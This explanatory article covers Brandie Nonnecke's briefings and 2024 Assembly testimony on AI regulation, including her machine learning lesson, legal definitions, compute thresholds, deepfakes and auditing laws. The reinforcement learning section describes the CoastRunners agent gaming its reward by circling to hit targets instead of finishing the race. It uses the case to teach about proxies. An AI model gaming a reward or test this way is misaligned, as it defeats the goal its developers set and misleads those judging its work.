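# Brandie Nonnecke's testimony and briefings to US and California lawmakers on artificial intelligence

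## When and where Nonnecke has addressed lawmakers

Brandie Nonnecke is a technology policy researcher who has advised lawmakers in Washington and Sacramento on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2019. She was the founding director of the CITRIS Policy Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now senior policy director at Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy organisation. Her only known testimony on AI was on 27 February 2024, before the California State Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Her known contacts with Congress were briefings for lawmakers or their staff, held outside formal hearings in February 2019 and November 2023.

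### Career

Nonnecke began her career in graphic design. *Mitigating risks, maximizing benefits*, a 2024 profile by Karen Vo, traces her change of career to a job at Iowa State University. While building a website for a center that worked in rural Uganda, Nonnecke noticed that most people who had to walk far for clean water owned cell phones. She became interested in telecommunications policy, earned a doctorate at Pennsylvania State University in 2013, and then took a research post at Berkeley. In 2014 she worked there with the office of Gavin Newsom, then lieutenant governor, to help develop the California Report Card, an online tool that let residents grade the state government and see one another's suggestions. Nonnecke told Vo that she had not realized at the time that the team was building a recommender system, the kind of software that picks posts for a social media feed. Ten years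 later, she gave the Assembly committee a recommender system as her first example of AI.

In late 2018, Nonnecke became the first director of the Policy Lab at CITRIS (the Center for Information Technology Research in the Interest of Society), a research institute that spans four University of California (UC) campuses. The job involved contact with legislators, since the lab recruits researchers from the four campuses to help draft bills and to brief the state legislature and Congress. She also co-chaired the UC Presidential Working Group on Artificial Intelligence, which in October 2021 released recommendations for the university's own use of AI, and then joined its successor, the UC AI Council. She drew on her experience of helping the university write rules for itself in several of her answers in 2024.

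By the summer of 2025, Nonnecke had apparently left Berkeley for Americans for Responsible Innovation. Her Tech Policy Press biography puts her Berkeley posts in the past tense, and her page at Americans for Responsible Innovation lists among her writings an analysis of the White House's AI Action Plan from the week of its release in July 2025. The organization still listed her on its staff in late August 2026.

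In 2025 Nonnecke also sat on the five-member board of the California Privacy Protection Agency. Robert Rivas, the speaker of the Assembly, appointed her, according to CITRIS's *Nonnecke named to state privacy protection agency board*. The agency enforces California's consumer privacy laws and its board adopts regulations under them, so she was making rules as well as advising on them. Transcripts from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) list her as a board member at the meetings of 24 July and 26 September 2025. On 12 January 2026 the agency announced that Rivas had appointed the civil liberties lawyer Nicole Ozer, as UC Law SF (2026) reported. Ozer replaced Nonnecke, according to Suzanne Smalley's *California privacy agency appoints surveillance expert to board*.

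### Testimony and briefings

Witnesses at congressional hearings speak on the record. House rules require witnesses from outside government to submit a written statement and a disclosure form before the hearing. Asad Ramzanali's *Truth-in-Testimony Disclosure Form* (2025), for a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing, required a curriculum vitae and answers about any grants, contracts or payments related to the hearing's subject, and any post as a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in it. A committee may print the whole proceeding afterwards. For example, the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is the record of a subcommittee hearing on 12 September 2023.

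State hearings can be just as easy to trace. Stanford Law School's *Stanford Law’s Dan Ho Testifies Before the California State Senate* (2024) provides the video and written testimony from law professor Daniel Ho's appearance at a California Senate hearing on AI in February 2024.

A briefing usually produces no such record, and the public learns of it if a participant describes it. The only descriptions of Nonnecke's two Washington visits come from the university that employed her. They are adequate sources for the dates, audiences and general subject, but a university reporting on its own outreach has little reason to mention sceptical questions or unproductive meetings. Neither account describes how any member of Congress responded.

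### Washington, 2019 and 2023

The first visit lasted two days in late February 2019, a few months after the Policy Lab opened. An executive order on American leadership in AI, which President Trump had signed on 11 February, prompted the trip. CITRIS reports in *CITRIS to U.S. Capitol to help inform tech policy* (2019) that Nonnecke went with the institute's director, Costas Spanos, and Michelle Moskowitz of Berkeley's government relations office. They met with congressional representatives and their staff, and with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

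Nonnecke and Spanos briefed nearly 50 congressional staffers in a session titled "Harnessing the Power of AI." One aim of the trip was to explain where the technology stood and where it might be in 20 years, and to identify policy priorities around privacy and data security. In the clearest request that CITRIS reports, Nonnecke said the delegation was asking Congress to keep funding AI research through agencies such as the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, including work that combines technical research with the social sciences and humanities. A research institute would naturally benefit from such funding, and the visit was also meant to introduce the new lab to people who might call on it later. CITRIS does not report any advice on how to regulate AI.

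Nonnecke made her second visit in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's public release, as part of a group of UC researchers. President Biden had just signed an executive order on the safe development and use of AI. According to Vo, whose profile is the only known account of the trip, the group gave briefings before the Senate Commerce Committee and members of Congress and spoke to the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Vo calls these sessions briefings, though "before the Senate Commerce Committee" could suggest testimony.

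Nonnecke also spoke at a roundtable with the people who had drafted the executive order, and gave them direct feedback on it. This may have been the most consequential meeting of the trip, since the drafters knew the text and could explain or defend it. Vo does not report what the feedback was, and it is unknown whether it included the criticism Nonnecke made in Sacramento three months later, that the order treated computing power as a stand-in for risk. Nonnecke told Vo that the delegation wanted to "cut through the hype" and give a more nuanced view than headlines about robots replacing workers, a theme that came up again at the Assembly hearing.

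### The Assembly hearing of 27 February 2024

The hearing, titled "Understanding AI: Myths, Magic, and Machine Learning", was informational, meaning that the committee met in public to learn about a subject, with no bill up for a vote. The agenda, in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Understanding AI* (2024), lists Nonnecke as the only speaker on the first panel, an introduction to artificial intelligence.

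Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, opened the hearing by explaining its purpose. According to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), she said the committee had not held an informational hearing on AI since 2018. Only a handful of bills had dealt directly with AI the year before, and just one had become law, but Assembly members had now introduced more than 30. Bauer-Kahan wanted to shape these into a single regulatory framework, flexible enough to last as the technology changed. She thought companies would benefit from the clarity as much as the public would from the protection. She also wanted the rules to be consistent with those elsewhere, because California's companies operate internationally.

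The members first needed a shared idea of what they were regulating. Bauer-Kahan said the committee had struggled for years to define AI. She had invited the chairs of other committees whose work AI was likely to affect, and Al Muratsuchi, who chaired the education committee, attended and asked questions.

Her opening remarks covered self-driving cars in San Francisco, firefighting in the Central Valley, automated decision tools that repeat historical bias, and political disinformation. She also mentioned a story in that day's *Los Angeles Times* about fake nude pictures of students at a Beverly Hills high school. Much of this concerned generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video, as ChatGPT does. Nonnecke began by saying that she agreed with some of these remarks and not with others, and that too much attention to generative AI would distract from older systems already making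 decisions about people.

The later panels took up narrower questions:

| Panel | Subject | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction to artificial intelligence | Brandie Nonnecke |
| 2 | Defining AI in California code | Ashkan Soltani, executive director of the California Privacy Protection Agency; Gerard de Graaf, the European Union's senior envoy for digital to the United States |
| 3 | AI issues and policy solutions | Hany Farid, computer scientist, UC Berkeley; Orly Lobel, law professor, University of San Diego; Sorelle Friedler, computer scientist, Haverford College |

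Nonnecke spoke first, which gave her some influence over the terms later speakers used. De Graaf referred back to her when he described the European Union's risk-based approach to regulation, and joked that he might not match her explanation of machine learning with apples and tomatoes. Soltani noted that she had recommended risk assessments, which document what harm a system could do and what its makers or users have done to prevent it. His agency, whose board Nonnecke joined the following year, was already drafting rules that would require these assessments.

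After her slide presentation, five members questioned her. Buffy Wicks asked what regulatory framework she would recommend to a legislature that moves much more slowly than the technology, and later whether the industry was regulating itself effectively. Josh Lowenthal asked how government could use AI to deliver services better. Josh Hoover asked how to account for bias, citing the troubled rollout of Google's Gemini, and which founding principles AI developers should follow. Muratsuchi described a UCLA student whose final paper was so unlike the weekly assignments that he now wondered whether the student had used ChatGPT. He asked how AI would affect education and jobs in the field.

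Bauer-Kahan asked the most questions. She wanted details about what risk assessments and audits involve. She also asked where Californians already encounter AI and which problems the committee should address first. Some advocates had urged a hard limit on how advanced AI systems may become. Bauer-Kahan thought this unfeasible and asked for Nonnecke's view. Her last questions were about the privacy of Californians' data in state pilot programs and about deepfake pornography.

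Nonnecke referred Hoover's question about holding companies accountable for deepfakes to Farid, who was due to speak later. When Muratsuchi asked whether the next day's UC meeting on AI would discuss AI's effect on teaching careers, she said she was unsure.

No member disputed Nonnecke's answers in February 2024, but the format did not encourage debate. When the same committee met on 22 April 2025, it had 14 bills on the agenda, and Bauer-Kahan allowed two witnesses on each side two minutes each (CalMatters, 2025). Witnesses at that kind of hearing argue for or against a particular text, with an opponent in the room. Nonnecke had far more time and no opponent on her panel, so the exchange is a good guide to what she thinks but a weaker one to how her proposals would stand up to a company lobbyist or a sceptical legislator.

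The transcript contains errors typical of speech-recognition software. In places, CITRIS appears as "Citrus", the EU AI Act as the "EUAI act", and an error rate as an "air rate". These are easy to correct, but another error reverses the meaning. Nonnecke appears to say that there can never be an AI system "that is bias", but the surrounding argument makes sense only if she said that no system can be free of bias. Quoting closely from the transcript is risky without checking the video, which would settle such cases.

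### Other appearances

Web searches that returned many records from congress.gov and govinfo, the federal government's publishing site, found no congressional hearing with Nonnecke as a witness. Web and news searches also found no second California hearing. This does not rule out either, particularly in California, where the searches could easily have missed two minutes of testimony at a bill hearing because they did not look up her name in the CalMatters database.

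Nonnecke certainly had more contact with lawmakers than the dated events show. In its 2019 article, CITRIS announced an AI policy briefing at the State Capitol on 1 April that year, which the Policy Lab was to host with Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. It is unclear whether the briefing took place or whether Nonnecke spoke. When Bauer-Kahan thanked Nonnecke at the end of the 2024 panel, she mentioned that the two had spent time together and told members that Nonnecke remained available for questions. Such conversations may well have influenced the drafting of bills more than the hearing did, but there is no public record of them.

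Since Nonnecke moved to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the organisation's president, Brad Carson, has testified before the Senate Commerce Committee on Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from much liability for what their users post. Carson urged senators not to give AI companies a similar immunity, and not to override state AI laws without a federal accountability framework in their place, according to MacKenzie in *ARI President Brad Carson Urges Congress Not to Repeat Section 230’s Mistakes*. This testimony should not be counted as Nonnecke's own.

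## What AI is and which uses the law should cover

Nonnecke spent most of her presentation on 27 February 2024 explaining how machine learning works. She wanted members to see that "AI" covers several techniques, most of them older than ChatGPT, and that a law written for one of them would not cover the others.

### The lesson in machine learning

Machine learning software works out its own rules from data, while ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. According to the CalMatters transcript, Nonnecke started with the ordinary kind, using the rule that anything round and red with a stem is an apple. This rule rejects a green apple, which is a false negative, and accepts a red tomato, which is a false positive.

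In supervised learning, people label examples as apples or tomatoes, and an algorithm learns which features go with each label. The developers hold back some labelled examples to test the model and count its errors. Suppose a model tested on 50 apples and 50 tomatoes labels 5 of the apples as tomatoes and 10 of the tomatoes as apples. Its false negative rate for apples is 10%, and its false positive rate is 20%. Nonnecke pointed out that labelling takes a lot of work and the people who do it make mistakes and have biases.

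Unsupervised learning uses no labels. The algorithm sorts examples into groups that share features, including features a person might never notice. Nonnecke imagined one group of speckled things with a single stem and another of shiny red things, often with water droplets on them. She warned that this method could produce more errors, because features such as droplets have nothing to do with being a tomato. Labelled data can also mislead an algorithm this way. The background paper that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee prepared for the hearing describes a tool trained on labelled pictures of skin. Many of the pictures of cancerous moles included a ruler, and the tool learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer.

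Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error, rewarding good results and punishing bad ones. To show how it can go wrong, Nonnecke played a well-known video of a speedboat that never finishes its race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the experiment. The game, CoastRunners, gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI's researchers assumed that software seeking a high score would finish the race. Instead, the software found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

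The researchers' goal was winning the race, and points were a proxy for it. In the transcript, Nonnecke reverses the two, saying that winning "was just a proxy for points". A proxy can work well until a person or program starts aiming for it directly. Nonnecke later made much the same complaint about laws that use computing power as a proxy for risk.

Deep learning passes data through many layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights. A model can have so many weights that nobody can easily say why it gave a particular answer, so people often call it a black box. Nonnecke told members not to believe anyone who says there is no way to look inside. She gave the example of counterfactual testing, which changes one input to see whether the result changes. An auditor could change only the gender on a job application. This would show whether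 gender affects the score, but not how the model arrives at it, so the method is better at catching discrimination than at explaining a decision.

These techniques can be combined. Nonnecke noted that ChatGPT, for example, uses both deep learning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. She thought the most disruptive change was the shift from models that did one job to foundation models, which developers train once on a broad range of data and then adapt to many purposes. A regulator cannot tell from a foundation model whether it will be used to write poems or screen job applicants, so such models fit awkwardly into the kind of law Nonnecke went on to recommend.

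### Legal definitions

Nonnecke showed the committee three definitions of AI and drew attention to the phrase "human-defined". The 2020 federal definition covers only systems with "human-defined" objectives. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary federal guidance on AI risk, left the phrase out of its 2023 definition. Her European Union slide seems to have used an earlier draft, since its wording differs from the agreed text in the committee's background paper. The table uses the agreed text and adds the definition California adopted later in 2024.

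| Definition | Whose objectives count | Other notable wording |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Initiative Act (US, 2020) | "human-defined objectives" | Uses machine and human inputs |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (US, 2023) | "a given set of objectives" | "engineered or machine-based" |
| EU AI Act (text agreed by early 2024) | "explicit or implicit objectives" | The system "infers" how to generate outputs |
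| AB 2885 (California, 2024) | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "engineered or machine-based"; the system can "infer" |

De Graaf, the EU envoy, used a self-driving car to explain the difference. Its programmers tell it to obey San Francisco's traffic rules, which is an explicit objective. The car may also learn to save fuel or give passengers a smoother ride without being told to. Under the 2020 wording, a company could argue that the law did not apply because a harmful objective learned this way was not human-defined.

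The EU definition requires that a system "infers", which De Graaf said leaves out spell checkers, spreadsheet sums and credit scorecards that apply fixed criteria. This exclusion poorly serves Nonnecke's main concern, since a lender can refuse someone a loan using a fixed scorecard just as it can using one learned from data. The California Privacy Protection Agency's draft rules, reproduced in the committee's background paper, avoided the problem by defining "automated decisionmaking technology" as well as AI. The agency gave the example of a company that uses spreadsheet formulas to decide which employees to fire.

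Bauer-Kahan's AB 2885 settled how California law defines artificial intelligence. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's April 2024 analysis of the bill, *AB 2885*, counted 63 bills and resolutions in the 2023–24 session that mentioned artificial intelligence, up from 13 in the session before. Many had their own definitions, and several still used the term "human-defined", including one of Bauer-Kahan's own. AB 2885 adapted a definition that the EU had also followed, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy countries. It took the phrase "engineered or machine-based" from NIST, in case future systems run on living tissue. Governor Newsom signed the bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2025, according to EPIC's *California Legislative Session Roundup*.

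Nonnecke's slides favoured this outcome, but the background paper and both witnesses on the next panel did too, so it is hard to credit her in particular. Other California laws have since adopted the definition, including AB 316 of 2025, which stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

### The argument for regulating uses

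When Buffy Wicks asked what framework California should adopt, Nonnecke recommended the EU's risk-based regulation, which sets stricter rules for more dangerous uses. De Graaf later explained that the EU bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens for loyalty and some facial recognition by police. High-risk uses, in areas such as healthcare and welfare benefits, must meet strict requirements before they go on the market, much as a lawnmower must meet safety standards. Most other uses face few rules or none, and de Graaf estimated that the EU effectively regulates only 10% to 15% of AI.

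Nonnecke's case for this approach, put together from her answers to Wicks and Bauer-Kahan, runs as follows:

1. Simple forms of machine learning already make decisions that affect people's rights.
2. AI techniques change faster than legislators can rewrite the law.
3. People can sue over a discriminatory tool, but only after it has harmed them.
4. The law should therefore require checks on high-risk uses before release, whatever technique a product uses.

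There is good evidence that simple systems already affect people. The committee's background paper cites a 2016 ProPublica investigation of COMPAS, a tool that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk far more often than white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants as low risk more often than Black defendants. These are the false positives and false negatives from Nonnecke's fruit lesson, but here they could affect a defendant's liberty. Amazon dropped a hiring tool in 2015 after finding that it disadvantaged women. Neither system generated text or images, so a law limited to generative AI would not have covered them.

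AI changes quickly, which is a good reason to keep particular techniques out of a statute. But the EU's experience suggests that a law about uses can also become outdated. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in 2021 focused on the risks of particular uses. ChatGPT came out during the negotiations, and de Graaf told the committee that the EU decided it needed a separate chapter for generative AI. A model with thousands of possible uses did not fit easily into a list of dangerous ones. Nonnecke praised the Act for being "agnostic to the type of AI" and mentioned "additional safeguards for certain types", but did not discuss how far those safeguards departed from that principle.

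Nonnecke overstated the contrast between European checks and American lawsuits. The law professor Orly Lobel told the same hearing that the US Food and Drug Administration had already approved hundreds of medical devices that use AI, so Americans do check some products before sale. Advance checks also have drawbacks. Bauer-Kahan, who had worked on corporate compliance, worried that expensive rules would leave only large companies able to compete. Lobel objected to holding AI to a standard of perfection that nobody applies to human decision makers. She thought a hiring tool with some bias could still be better than the manager it replaces, and that keeping it off the market would also do harm.

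Europe has also been slow to introduce the advance checks. De Graaf expected the Act to start applying by early May 2024. It entered into force that August, with most of its high-risk rules due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those rules to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. For years after Nonnecke recommended the model, people in Europe still had to rely largely on remedies after harm had occurred.

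### Generative AI and "hype"

Bauer-Kahan asked which AI issues were most critical. Nonnecke answered that the committee should avoid chasing the hype, and that Californians would be hurt "if we only focus on generative AI". Her answer still holds as a warning against ignoring older systems, since making chatbots safer would not make COMPAS fairer.

It has held up less well as a judgement of where the greatest risks lie. Criminals were already using generative AI to do serious damage in 2024. The committee's background paper describes scammers who faked a company's chief financial officer and other staff on a video call in Hong Kong and stole $25.6 million. According to the paper, even the most advanced generative AI could not go beyond its training data. By 2025 California legislators were more worried about what the models might do. In *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most advanced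 models, they wrote that advances in capabilities could pose catastrophic risks. These risks come from what a model can do, whatever its developer sells it for, so a list of high-risk uses such as hiring and lending does little to control them. Regulators would need rules for the models as well.

### Compute thresholds and limits on AI's advance

Nonnecke shared Bauer-Kahan's doubts about a hard limit on AI's advance, calling it "completely infeasible" because companies would carry on regardless. She also criticised President Biden's executive order for using computing power as a proxy for risk. She said developers would train models with slightly less computing power than the order's threshold, and that the field was moving toward models that do more with less computing power. She advised the committee to look at where people use AI and what could go wrong there.

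A compute threshold triggers legal rules when training a model takes more than a set number of computing operations. The EU AI Act focuses on uses but also has a compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and gives its developer extra duties, if training took more than 10^25 operations. California set a threshold ten times higher in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the figure as more than 10^26 operations.

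SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and the law also covers incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework.

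A computing threshold is practical because a developer can estimate how much computing a training run will need before starting it, whereas nobody can be sure what the finished model will be able to do. A high threshold also spares small companies. SB 53's author, Senator Scott Wiener, defended the threshold on these grounds in a California legislative analysis, which described the companies covered as spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Used this way, the threshold roughly identifies which companies should answer questions, and they can then address actual risks in their answers.

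Nonnecke gave no example of a developer training just under a limit, and the executive order was only four months old when she spoke. SB 53 counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a company cannot stay under the limit by splitting the work into stages. Her point about efficiency is harder to answer. The California Legislature conceded in the text of the law that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and require more legislation. Newsom's reasoning was very close to Nonnecke's when he vetoed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and stricter bill, in September 2024. He warned in his veto message that smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous, and objected that the bill ignored whether a system would be used in a high-risk setting.

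Nonnecke's claim that a limit on AI's advance is infeasible was based on what companies would choose to do. Some evidence in the committee's background paper supported her. Industry leaders and public figures had called for a moratorium on more powerful AI in 2023, to no effect. But leading developers had also accepted conditional limits. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both published in 2023, each described circumstances in which the company would stop developing a more capable model until its safeguards were adequate. Companies can rewrite such policies, and a voluntary pause by two of them would be very different from a ban by one state, which developers elsewhere could ignore. Nonnecke was probably right that California could not enforce a cap alone, but "completely infeasible" was too strong for limits in general, especially if governments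 or leading developers acted together.

### Sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes are a hard case for Nonnecke's advice against laws aimed at one type of AI, because generative AI has made them so easy to produce. When Bauer-Kahan raised the subject, Nonnecke began with existing law, under which victims can sue people who distribute such images. She was apparently referring to AB 602. The Office of Assemblymember Marc Berman announced that Newsom had signed the bill in *California Clamps Down on Nonconsensual Deepfake Pornography* (2019). The law allowed a victim to claim between $1,500 and $30,000 without proving a specific loss, or up to $150,000 if the defendant acted with malice.

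Nonnecke then asked how to prevent people from making the images at all. The company behind a closed model keeps the weights and can block requests for sexual images of real people. With an open model, anyone can download the weights. According to the transcript, she warned that a third party could "remove those model weights". She presumably meant the safeguards, since a model does not work without its weights. She called it a difficult area and did not propose a rule. Favouring closed models would have made her wider aims harder to achieve because, according to the committee's background paper, outsiders find it harder to detect bias in a model they cannot examine.

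Farid, the Berkeley computer scientist, did not think regulators could remove every open model from the internet or stop 15-year-olds from using them. He suggested pressuring the businesses that keep deepfake sites running, such as payment companies and cloud hosts. Labelling AI images would not help, he said, because a sexual image harms its victim even if everyone knows it is fake.

California took a similar approach in AB 621, a bill by Bauer-Kahan that Newsom signed on 13 October 2025. The bill, *Deepfake pornography* (California Legislature, 2025), extends liability to anyone who knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids the creation and distribution of these images. If a victim or prosecutor sends a company evidence that it is helping to keep a deepfake pornography service running, the company must stop within 30 days or be presumed liable. The maximum award rises to $50,000, or $250,000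 for malice, and prosecutors can seek penalties without proving actual harm.

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sponsored the bill because the older law did not cover companies that helped such sites operate, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 621* (2025). The industry group TechNet opposed it. California Civil Liberties Advocacy also objected, over concerns including free speech and platform liability, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of *AB 621*.

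AB 621 is compatible with Nonnecke's advice in that it regulates a harmful use rather than a particular technique. It defines the banned material by what an image shows and covers anything made or substantially altered "through digitization", so a fake made by hand in photo-editing software counts too. But it does not fully solve the problem of prevention that Nonnecke raised. The law defines a deepfake pornography service as one whose primary purpose is to create such images, which leaves out a general-purpose image model. And an individual who downloads an open model and makes a sexual image of a classmate is liable under AB 621 only after sharing it.

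## Risk assessments, outside auditors and access for researchers

Nonnecke skipped several slides to leave time for questions, but ended with a warning about third-party auditors. Companies would need to show that they complied with new AI laws, and a market of auditors and certifiers was growing to vouch for them. According to CalMatters, she told the committee that some companies could pay for a certificate without a thorough check, which would give the public "a false sense of security". She wanted someone to oversee the auditors and suggested that they might need licences. When Wicks asked for a regulatory framework a few minutes later, Nonnecke recommended risk assessments, again on the condition that someone oversee the auditors.

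The company being audited pays the auditor, so a strict auditor can lose business to a lenient one. Nonnecke warned that this could become a problem, but the market for such audits barely existed at the time, and she named no firm that had been too lenient.

### What a risk assessment contains

Bauer-Kahan said risk assessments had become a buzzword and asked what they look like. Nonnecke referred her to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary federal guidance, but did not go through its steps. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Nonnecke's example of bias, a hiring tool that screens out women more often than men, can illustrate each function, here with invented figures.

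1. **Govern.** The employer decides who is responsible for the tool, who can stop its use and how much risk is acceptable.
2. **Map.** Staff write down what the tool does, whom it affects and what could go wrong. This one picks applicants for interview, and it could reject women unfairly.
3. **Measure.** Of 1,000 men and 1,000 women who apply, the tool passes 300 men and 180 women. The women's rate of 18% is only 60% of the men's rate of 30%. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 80% as a sign of possible discrimination, so the employer looks for the cause.
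4. **Manage.** The employer retrains the tool, restricts its use or drops it, and records why. It keeps measuring afterwards, because both the applicants and the software will change.

In an audit, an outsider checks this work. The auditor might rerun the figures, or ask why the employer never compared older applicants with younger ones. Nonnecke was especially worried about such omissions. She said a company could hide behind an assessment by listing the risks it had found and fixed, and nobody would know which risks it had not looked for.

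The steps are harder to follow for a foundation model, because its developer cannot list every job it will do. Nonnecke and colleagues at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity had written a guide, called a profile, to applying the NIST framework to these general-purpose systems. Under the profile, developers should identify foreseeable uses and misuses, set limits on acceptable risk in advance, have testers attack the model, and use the results to decide whether to release it. The profile assigns each task to the company in the supply chain with the knowledge to do it. For example, a model developer can test for dangerous abilities, but only an employer using the model in hiring can see who gets interviews.

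### Bias

When Hoover asked about bias, Nonnecke gave one of her longest answers. She said AI does not create bias but reproduces what is already in society, and so provides evidence of it. That evidence is useful, since an employer can measure a tool's decisions more easily than a manager's hunches. But the claim that AI does not create bias goes too far, because a tool trained mostly on men's applications may make more mistakes about women even if every past hiring decision was fair.

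Nonnecke cited a NIST report that describes human, institutional and statistical bias. All three could affect the hiring tool. Managers may have underrated women in the reviews used as training data, the company may have promoted few women, and the sample may contain too few women for the tool to learn from. Nonnecke said that no one can remove every form of bias at once, so an assessor has to decide which matters most for a given use.

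A simple example supports her point. Suppose an employer has rated 400 of 1,000 male applicants and 200 of 1,000 female applicants as good prospects. A tool that matched those ratings perfectly would pass men at twice the rate of women. To pass both at the same rate, it would have to reject some men with good ratings, accept some women with poor ones, or do both. If the ratings are unfair, equal rates may be the better target, but auditors cannot determine that from the data alone. Two competent auditors could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same tool unless a law or standard specifies which measure to use.

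### Self-regulation

Nonnecke did not want industry to make that choice alone. She expected experts to agree on good practice over time, as they had in cybersecurity, but thought it was too early for such agreement. Until then, she wanted companies to be open about how they assess risk and to be held accountable for doing it poorly. When Wicks asked whether the industry was regulating itself effectively, Nonnecke said no, because companies have an incentive to assess risk in ways that let them keep operating.

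She was slightly more generous that July, when MIT Technology Review asked about the promises seven leading AI companies had made to the White House a year earlier. The eight voluntary commitments had produced some progress, according to CITRIS's *Nonnecke weighs in on AI companies’ self-regulation*, and Nonnecke thought the country should hold the companies to them. But she said the companies were "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated". Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* also described adherence as patchy after a year. Because there was some adherence, Nonnecke's "no" is fairer as a judgement on whether voluntary promises are enough than on whether they have any effect.

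### Objections to mandatory audits

Industry groups have used much the same facts to argue against compulsory audits. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, complained that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, rules of professional conduct and the resources to do the work, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Another industry letter called the field "virtually non-existent", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Nonnecke had also acknowledged the lack of standards, but she concluded that government should help make auditors trustworthy.

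The Assembly committee lists several failed attempts by legislators to require audits in 2025. Early versions of SB 53, the law on the most advanced models, and SB 243, on companion chatbots, required independent audits, but neither bill still had the requirement when it passed. Newsom vetoed a third bill, on children's use of chatbots, which had also required audits at one stage. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards. That conclusion is rather generous to the industry's argument, since the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, two of the groups that wanted such a framework, opposed the 2025 bill to start building one.

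Cost is a simpler objection. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that running a register of auditors would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). Companies would also have to pay for the audits. Licensing auditors could make both problems worse by limiting their supply and favouring large firms that can afford the paperwork. This would also hurt small AI companies, which have less revenue to pay for audits and would have fewer auditors to choose from.

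### California's register of auditors

Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, directly addresses Nonnecke's warning. The Government Operations Agency must open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct audits that the law covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must sign their reports and avoid interests that could compromise their independence. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate auditors, remove them from the register and refer them to the attorney general.

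The register falls short of the licence Nonnecke had in mind. To register, auditors pay a fee and supply information about themselves, and the bill's official summary mentions no test of competence. The agency may write further regulations, but it will need people who can tell a good audit from a bad one. Ashkan Soltani, who ran the privacy agency, warned the 2024 hearing that government would always be at a disadvantage without more technical staff.

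The rules on conflicts of interest also changed. The 2025 version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing anyone who had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, and otherwise relies on a general test of whether an interest would impair their independence. An auditor who hopes to be hired later therefore still has a reason to be lenient. Accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some requirements because the state already regulates them. This exemption is sensible in itself, but it may give established accounting firms an advantage over AI specialists.

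A companion law, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, comes closer to testing competence. It sets up a voluntary scheme for "independent verification organizations", which must have suitable expertise and credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The 2025 version of the bill would have given certified AI products a presumption against liability for harm, so a lax certificate could have protected a company in court as well as reassured its customers. The version before the Assembly committee in July 2026 no longer included that presumption.

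Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI called the laws a step in the right direction, though it would prefer federal requirements.

Nonnecke's testimony may have helped AB 1405, whose author chaired the hearing where she gave the warning, but the idea was already circulating. Only a month after she spoke, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, recommended work on certifying AI auditors. The Senate Judiciary Committee cited the agency's report in support of the bill.

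### Who must be assessed

A register of auditors matters only if someone is required to hire them. Bauer-Kahan had been trying since 2023 to regulate the automated tools that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, the older systems Nonnecke wanted the committee to remember. Her 2024 bill, AB 2930, would have required developers and users of such tools to assess them for discrimination. The Senate narrowed the bill to employment and let it die that August without a final vote.

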